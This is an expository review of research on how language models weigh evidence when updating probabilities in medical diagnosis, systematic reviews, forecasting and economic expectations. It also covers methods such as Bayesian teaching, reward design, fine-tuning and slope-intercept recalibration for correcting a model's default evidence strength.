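The model clearly distinguished between weak and strong changes, so it wasn't treating all evidence as equally strong. It responded more to bad news than to good news. Part of this difference comes from the limits of the scale, since an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. After a correction for this, the difference disappeared for subtle changes (and even reversed slightly) but remained for larger ones. The remaining difference may not be a mistake, because a drop in oxygen could be stronger evidence than an equally large rise, and the study had no true likelihood ratios to check against.

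Zeng and Zhang also kept the measurements fixed and changed the previous estimate given to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. A Bayesian who accepted those figures as a starting point would often move more, though Zeng and Zhang present the shift as a failure. If the measurements had a likelihood ratio of 10, Bayes' rule would give 53% and 99%, a gap of 46 points. The previous estimates in this test were arbitrary and deserved no weight, but the model had no information showing that.

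In normal use, the previous estimate comes from the model itself. Seeing it increased the average error of all eight open models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. Even without its earlier estimates, Qwen3-8B had an average squared error of 0.281, which is worse than if it had always answered 50%. A model that predicts well might benefit from seeing its own earlier estimates.

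Models can also make mistakes when they have little evidence. Researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models the details of 29 cases in stages. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate list of the diseases that might explain the symptoms. A model that leaves a disease off this list may never suggest the test that would reveal it.

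### Small and biased studies

Doctors often rely on systematic reviews, in which experts collect the studies on a question and judge how far to trust them. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models reach the same conclusions as the experts when given the same studies. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a nonprofit organisation. A typical question is whether strokes are more, less or equally common with one treatment compared with another. The model can also answer that the effect is uncertain or that there isn't enough data.

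DeepSeek V3, the best of 24 models, agreed with the reviewers on 62% of the questions. It agreed 92% of the time when each study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models aren't sceptical enough of weak studies.

The 41% could also include the opposite mistake. Suppose a review covers three trials of equal size, and each finds a benefit 1.5 standard errors above zero. None of them is convincing alone, but together they put the benefit 2.6 standard errors above zero, which is usually enough to conclude that the treatment works. A model that answers "no difference" has given the trials too little weight. In another review, three trials might each report a clear benefit but be so badly run that the reviewers call the effect uncertain. A model that concludes the treatment works has given those trials too much weight.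 In both reviews, no single study supports the reviewers' answer.

Two other results are better evidence that the models weren't sceptical enough. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer. Their accuracy was also lower when the reviewers had less confidence in the evidence. Telling the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence didn't remove this pattern.

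Even so, some of the models' mistakes may come from missing information. Full text was available for only 114 of the 329 studies, and an abstract often doesn't show that a trial was badly run. The measure of agreement between studies also depends on DeepSeek V3, which assessed each study's findings separately. Some questions may have low agreement only because that model misread the studies.

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on a benchmark of clinical questions. The models correctly answered about 90% of questions from structured guidelines, but only 60–70% of those from Cochrane reviews or guidelines written as ordinary prose. They could reason moderately well about the quality of evidence when the prompt supplied relevant information.

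The odds of a correct answer were about 30% higher for each doubling of a review's citations. At that rate, a model that was right 60% of the time about one group of reviews would be right 81% of the time about reviews with 16 times as many citations. Models may partly remember the conclusions of famous reviews, and those reviews may also have clearer answers. If models rely on memory, a good score on published reviews doesn't show that they could weigh new studies.

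### Revising a forecast after news

News is harder to weigh than a medical test because headlines have no published likelihood ratios. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, therefore used human forecasters as the comparison for models. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each made up of a question from the forecasting site Metaculus and a news article. A model answers first as of the day the question was posted, then again as of the day of the article, with the article's headline in the prompt. The researchers compare the change in the model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's forecast between the same two dates.

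They conclude that the models' revisions are much too small, but their data don't establish this. As Jhang points out, the main text never directly compares the size of the models' revisions with the size of the crowd's. It gives the average squared difference between them, which was between 0.023 and 0.027, or a typical gap of about 15 or 16 points. A 15-point gap would result if a model stayed still while the crowd moved 15 points, or the reverse.

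The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probabilities before making the comparison:

> rescaled probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2 × crowd's probability)

This formula turns a rise from 60% to 90% into a rise from 57% to 70%. The models' answers didn't go through it, so a model that also moved from 60% to 90% would get a squared error of 0.027, about as large as the worst average in the study.

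Even without the rescaling, the crowd and the models were responding to different evidence. Weeks of news could have influenced the crowd between the two dates, but the model saw only one headline, so even a perfect forecaster in the model's position would often move less. Models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't revise a forecast by 2 or 3 percentage points, although the researchers counted changes that small by the crowd as real movement.

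The evidence on whether models underreact or overreact to news is mixed. When asked whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the two larger models chose "not at all" too often, which is some evidence of underreaction. The smallest model often predicted a rise when the crowd's forecast had fallen or stayed the same. Showing the models every article up to that date, instead of only the latest, made the larger ones predict more changes when the crowd's forecast hadn't moved.

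All six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so better models may behave differently. The crowd is also an imperfect standard, since Augenblick and Rabin found that human forecasters' beliefs moved too much. A clearer test would show models and people the same article and plot the models' revisions against the people's on the same scale.

### Entrenchment and overreaction together

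The predictability test does not require comparison with a human crowd. He and colleagues applied it to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, using three system prompts and three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type.

On forecasting questions, the average slope was 0.037 per step of reasoning. If a model starts at 20% on one question and 80% on another, this slope moves its answers about 2 points further apart at each step, reaching about 7% and 93% after ten steps. On contested opinions, the average slope was nearly three times as large.

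When two copies of a model instead debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, and none of the 18 was statistically distinguishable from zero. So entrenchment may depend on how a model reasons.

These results seem to contradict the finding that models overreact to biochemical experiments. But He and colleagues studied only the reasoning itself and left responses to outside evidence for future work. A model could overreact whenever evidence arrives and become entrenched in between. Suppose one treats every result as having a likelihood ratio of 3, when the true ratio is 1.5:

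| Event | Correct belief | Model's belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| A result supports the hypothesis | 60% | 75% |
| The model reasons further | 60% | 80% |
| A result counts against the hypothesis | 50% | 57% |

The model's belief moves too far after both results, and it also rises without new evidence. If a researcher recorded its beliefs only at the start and end, the two errors would partly offset each other. The researcher could separate them by measuring belief just before each piece of evidence, just after it, and again after further reasoning.

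The two studies used different models and different tasks. Their findings are compatible, but neither study shows that the same model makes both errors.

### Where a wrong default is most dangerous

A default does more harm where people seldom learn whether they were right. Even when they do learn, overreaction to a weak test can persist through a lot of experience. In the opening example, the agent says 25% after a weak positive result when it should say 14%. If it learned the true diagnosis of every such patient, it would still need about 87 of them, on average, before the outcomes favoured the correct figure by 20 to 1. After the strong test, where it should say 53%, it would need about 17.

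Doctors often don't find out that they misjudged a test result, because treatment can hide the mistake. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 73% of practitioners would give antibiotics for suspected pneumonia even after a negative X-ray. Many of those patients would presumably recover without antibiotics, and the doctor might take their recovery as confirmation of the diagnosis. Forecasters eventually learn the answer to most questions, but it may take months, and one outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was too high.

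A default assumption about the strength of evidence is also more dangerous when the evidence is much noisier than it looks. A stress test and a urine culture can both come back "positive", but a positive stress test multiplies the odds of disease by about 2 and a positive urine culture by 9. Someone who has mostly dealt with strong tests has little reason to suspect that the stress test is weak.

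The harm a single error can do also matters. A chemist who overreacts to one poor yield can run the reaction again, but a patient can't undo an operation. A doctor who is right on average may therefore still do one patient serious harm.

This danger is mostly inferred. The nearest thing to direct evidence is that 78% of the practitioners said they would treat the imaginary woman with chest pain for ischaemia after a positive stress test, when her chance of having it was at most 11%. The studies of models compared the models' answers with published figures, experts' opinions or old records, and none followed patients whose doctors had acted on a model's probability. A doctor might well ignore a number that looked wrong. A model's recommendations also may not follow from the probabilities it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines this problem with medical cases.

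## Ways to correct a model's weighting of evidence

If a model's only problem is arithmetic, the simplest remedy is to let it reason or run code. Filbry and colleagues think this may remove the need for systems that force a model to follow Bayes' rule. But calculation can't supply a likelihood ratio that the prompt leaves out. If the model assumes the wrong ratio by default, accurate arithmetic won't correct it, so another remedy is needed.

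### Imitating a Bayesian's guesses

One option is to train a model to copy a program that follows Bayes' rule. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested this with a simulated travel assistant in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026). In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one and learns which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 simulated users has fixed preferences about these features, which the assistant must infer from the user's choices.

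The Bayesian program starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely, then drops every set that conflicts with a choice. In tests on new flights, it picks the right one 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters picked the right flight 37% or 38% of the time after five rounds, when guessing would give 33%.

The researchers then trained each model on 6,240 sample conversations. In one version, the assistant in the samples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended whatever the Bayesian program would have, including the program's early mistakes. They also tested the trained models on two tasks that weren't in the training data, choosing hotels and choosing real products in an online shop. These are the final accuracies for Gemma 2 9B:

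| Task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |

(The reference is the Bayesian program for flights and hotels, and a model trained directly on shopping for the last row.)

The other two models showed the same order on every task. Imitating mistakes works better than imitating correct answers because the correct answer in the first round depends on preferences that the assistant can't know yet. Copying it therefore doesn't teach a model what the evidence supports. The kind of mistake also matters. When the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma's final accuracy was only 45%.

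Some choices are much stronger evidence than others. If two flights differ only in price, the user's choice shows a lot about how much price matters to them. Before Bayesian teaching, Gemma didn't respond more to such choices. Afterward, more informative choices moved its beliefs further, but beyond a certain point stronger evidence made no further difference. This looks like the familiar underreaction to strong evidence, but Qiu and colleagues measured Gemma's beliefs about each feature separately, so they may have missed part of what it had learned.

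The teacher program is also built on an assumption, that users never make mistakes, so a single careless choice can permanently rule out a user's true preferences. When between 10% and 60% of simulated users' choices were wrong, trained Gemma did better than the program it had learned from. The trained models also beat the program with 500 real people, whose choices matched their own stated preferences only about 60% of the time. Imitating the program imperfectly seems to have helped here, but relying on that would be risky.

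In all the transfer tasks, the evidence was still someone's choice among a few options. The results are good evidence that models can learn to accumulate information over several rounds and use that skill in other tasks. They don't show that a model trained on flight choices would be any better at weighing other kinds of evidence, such as a blood test or a rumour.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for the source of the remaining errors. The Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct answers 69%. Both agreed less when three of the user's choices were random. The researchers then estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and calculated the best flight from those beliefs. This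 raised agreement only to 86% for the first model, but to 78% for the second. So the model with Bayesian training already uses its beliefs about as well as it can, and most of its remaining errors are in the beliefs themselves. (Some could also come from misreading the internal activity.)

### Rewarding probabilities or decisions

Training can also target the size of an update directly, if the trainer knows the correct probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the reward

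> reward = 1 − (stated probability − correct probability)²

They compared this with rewarding good decisions, such as whether to issue a hail warning. The penalties for a false alarm and a missed storm varied, so the probability of hail above which a warning was worthwhile ranged from 10% to 90%. The other two tasks used tables of past cases and notes on simulated patients. In all three tasks, the data came from a known model, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities.

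Rewarding the model for its probabilities made them more accurate, but improved its decisions in a separate conversation much less. Rewarding it for its decisions improved them but hardly changed its probabilities. This is a little surprising, since a model has to judge the strength of the evidence to decide well at nine different thresholds. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the decision. Splitting the training between the two rewards improved both the probabilities and the decisions, whether the model made its decision in the same conversation or a separate one.

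The improvements carried over to costs the model hadn't seen in training. But the researchers trained a separate version for each of the three tasks and didn't test transfer between domains, such as whether learning to weigh weather reports helps a model weigh evidence about patients.

Another experiment trained small models to follow a chosen formula for updating, including the one with separate exponents for the evidence and the prior odds. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* reports that this reduced errors in belief by 26.5% for parameter values that weren't in the training. The purpose was to imitate biased people, but the same method could presumably teach an exponent of 1. The evidence came from old London criminal trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the strength of each piece. People mostly agreed with the labels, but if they and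 Gemini share a wrong default, training will pass it on to the small models.

### Replacing one set of weights with another

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, measured the weights that models give to different kinds of economic news. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played either the head of a household forecasting its income or a chief executive forecasting profits. The forecast always started at 3% growth. The model then received one piece of news about its own household or firm and one about the national economy, each either +5% or −5%. Over 720 answers, the researchers fitted

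> new forecast = a × old forecast + b × own news + c × national news + d × (own news × national news)

They call this a behavioural Kalman filter, after a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. For households, the first three weights were:

| Model | Old forecast | Own news | National news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
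| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The last weight, d, was slightly negative for all three. The prompt gave no information about how reliable either kind of news was, so b and c are defaults with no correct values to compare them with. Wang and Liu instead require the first three weights to add up to 1. If the old forecast and both pieces of news are all 3%, the new forecast should also be 3%, but GPT-4o's weights add up to 1.67 and would make it 5%. This is an overreaction if the news consists of growth rates, but a higher forecast could be reasonable if the news consists of unexpected changes on top of the 3%. The paper's wording allows both readings.

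They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples of what they considered rational forecasts. For households, this changed its weights as follows:

| Weight on | Before | After | Stated target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old forecast | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Own news | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| National news | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Wang and Liu conclude that fine-tuning reduces the biases without removing them, because the weights still don't add up to 1. But the weights on the news are almost exactly on target, and the error in the weight on the old forecast may come from the training examples. For three of the four combinations of news, the tuned model always answered 6%, 4% or 2%. It would get these answers by adding 0.4 times its own news and 0.2 times the national news to the *whole* of the old forecast. The stated rule would give 4.2%, 2.2% and 0.2%. If the answers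 in the training examples were also calculated by adding to the whole forecast, the model learned the examples correctly.

The chief executive's weights on the news ended further from the target, at 0.49 and 0.30, and d stayed slightly different from zero. It's hard to tell how much fine-tuning helped there, because the average forecasts printed for Qwen before training are identical to those for Gemini.

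Since the tests used the same four combinations of news, they don't show whether the new weights would carry over to other forecasts. The researchers also chose the weights of 0.4 and 0.2 rather than estimating how much such news really predicts. Fine-tuning can replace a model's default weighting precisely, but the new weighting is only as accurate as the trainer's knowledge of the evidence.

### Letting a program combine the evidence

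A forecaster can give the model a smaller job instead of changing the model itself. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model assesses evidence but never makes the forecast. The model reads one piece of evidence at a time, without seeing the others, and judges how it bears on each possible answer. A program turns these judgments into likelihoods and combines them with a starting probability using Bayes' rule. The system keeps only one item from each group that seems to share a source. It also queries the model about each item several times and shrinks the likelihoods if the answers vary.

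The benchmark has 347 forecasting and research questions. With the same evidence, all five models tested were more accurate using LEAP than when they read everything and answered directly. The squared error of their probabilities fell for three of the five and rose very slightly for the other two. Chen and colleagues studied the reasons on 60 of the questions, using GPT-5.4-mini:

| Method | Squared error | Calibration error |
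| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Direct answers with LEAP's starting probability, average of two | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without the starting probability | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |

(Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.)

The method in the second row uses about as much computation as LEAP, so the improvement doesn't come just from asking the model more often or from a better starting point. LEAP also avoids order effects, and anyone can remove one piece of evidence and see how the forecast changes.

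But the likelihoods can still contain a wrong default strength. For questions where several options may be true, "strong support" means that the evidence has a probability of about 85% if the option is true and 15% if it is false. This gives a likelihood ratio of 5.7 to anything the model calls strong, whether it is a rumour or an official result. Some kinds of evidence, such as checks by a program, have their own values. Suppose three independent reports get the "strong support" label but each has a true ratio of 2. Starting from even odds, the program will do the arithmetic correctly and get 99.5%, but the true ratios give 89%.

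Asking the model repeatedly doesn't correct a consistent error in how it weighs evidence. If it calls the same weak report "strong" ten times out of ten, the answers agree, so the program doesn't adjust the likelihoods.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the overall scale was wrong. Halving every log likelihood ratio raised the squared error from 0.206 to 0.217, and doubling them raised it to 0.214. With 60 questions, those differences are small enough that the best scale could easily be some way from the default. The test also changed all the strengths by the same factor, which can't fix both errors if the system exaggerates weak evidence and understates strong evidence.

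*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model scores how typical an observation would be under each outcome and Bayes' rule combines the scores. The update is exact only if the likelihoods are correct and account for all the earlier evidence, and the paper states that neither condition is guaranteed.

### Checking the scale before using a model

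Someone who has test items with known likelihood ratios can measure a model's scale directly. The procedure is to record the model's probability just before and just after each item, convert both to log-odds and take the difference. The timing matters because, as Samanta and colleagues found, beliefs along the way can reveal errors that the final answer hides. Then fit a straight line:

> change in the model's log-odds = intercept + slope × true log likelihood ratio

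For a Bayesian, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a model starts at 50% each time and every item favours the hypothesis:

| True likelihood ratio | True log ratio | Model's change | Correct belief | Model's belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 60% | 66% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.94 | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.42 | 91% | 81% |
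| 30 | 3.40 | 1.86 | 97% | 87% |

The line has an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 0.4. A slope below 1 with a positive intercept means the model's scale is compressed, so it overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence. It switches between the two at a log likelihood ratio of 0.5/(1 − 0.4) = 0.83, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.3. With the same slope but an intercept of 0, the model would underreact to all evidence.

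For items that count against the hypothesis, the analyst should reverse the sign of both numbers before fitting the line. Otherwise the default raises belief on some items and lowers it on others, and the intercept can be near zero even though the scale is compressed.

Solving the equation for the true ratio gives the correction:

> corrected change = (model's change − 0.5) / 0.4

Suppose the same model reads a new report and raises its probability from 30% to 55%. Its log-odds rise by 1.05, which the formula corrects to 1.37, so the probability should be 63%. If another report raises the probability from 30% to 43%, the formula corrects the log-odds increase from 0.57 to 0.16, and the probability should be only 34%. The correction makes the first update larger and the second smaller, which multiplying both by the same factor can't do.

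Changes smaller than 0.5 would come out negative, which would turn weak support into opposition. It's better to treat these changes as zero, or to avoid the problem by fitting the power-law curve that describes people's answers to cards.

Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies any randomness in the model's answers by 2.5. If its log-odds typically vary by 0.3 from one attempt to the next, the corrected value varies by 0.75, enough to double or halve the odds. Averaging several answers reduces this variation. The line can also be fitted the other way round, to predict the true log ratio from the model's change. If the true log ratios in the test set have a standard deviation of 1, the formula then multiplies changes by 1.6 instead of 2.5. This gives more accurate corrections for evidence like that in the test set, but it pulls them towards the average strength of that evidence, which becomes a new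 default assumption.

The test items should look like the model's real work, and the prompt shouldn't state their likelihood ratios, or a capable model will just calculate the answers. Medical tests with published ratios are a good source of items, but four are far too few. The four that Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview produce a slope of about 0.7 and an intercept of 1.1, which looks like a compressed scale, but the slope is about 2 without the mammogram. Using the four-item line to correct the model might make it worse.

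### Where nobody knows the right answers

A correction that works in one domain may fail in another, because a model's slope and intercept depend on how hard the evidence is to judge and on what the task resembles. For example, applying a correction based on people's card curve to their basketball judgments can make them worse. According to the basketball curve, an event in a game that should move a fan from 50% to 75% moves the average fan to only 60%. The card-based correction would treat such a small move as overreaction to weak evidence and lower it to 59%.

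The tests based on belief movement and predictability don't require known likelihood ratios, so they can at least show that corrected beliefs still move too much or too little. If several independent sources answer the same questions, their agreement can also help estimate how reliable each one is.

A model can also abstain. Sun and colleagues added an option to defer when the probability was neither high nor low, and their models could use it without further training. But a model decides when to defer using the same probabilities that a wrong default distorts. Suppose the model in the invented example acts on its own only when it is more than 85% sure. After one strong item with a ratio of 10, it should be 91% sure, but it is only 81% sure and defers unnecessarily. After three independent weak items with a ratio of 1.5 each, it should be 77% sure and defer, but it is 88% sure and acts.

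It would be safer to decide when to defer without relying on a single probability. For example, a hospital could calculate its decision using several plausible slopes and intercepts, and ask a doctor whenever the results differ. It could also send every case to a doctor when nobody has checked that kind of evidence.

Those referrals can then provide the missing data. Once the outcomes are known, an analyst can fit a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome rise with the model's change in log-odds when the starting odds are held fixed. This gives a correction for the new domain without requiring any known likelihood ratios. The correction favours the average strength of evidence in that domain, which is the right default there. Including some of the checked cases in the model's prompt may also help, as it did when prompts included whether a reporter had been right.

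As with the medical tests, collecting enough cases takes longest for weak evidence. In the invented example, it would take an average of about 390 checked outcomes to favour the correct 60% over the model's 66% by 20 to 1. For the item with a ratio of 10, it would take only about 73. A model may therefore keep overreacting to weak evidence long after someone has corrected the rest of its scale.
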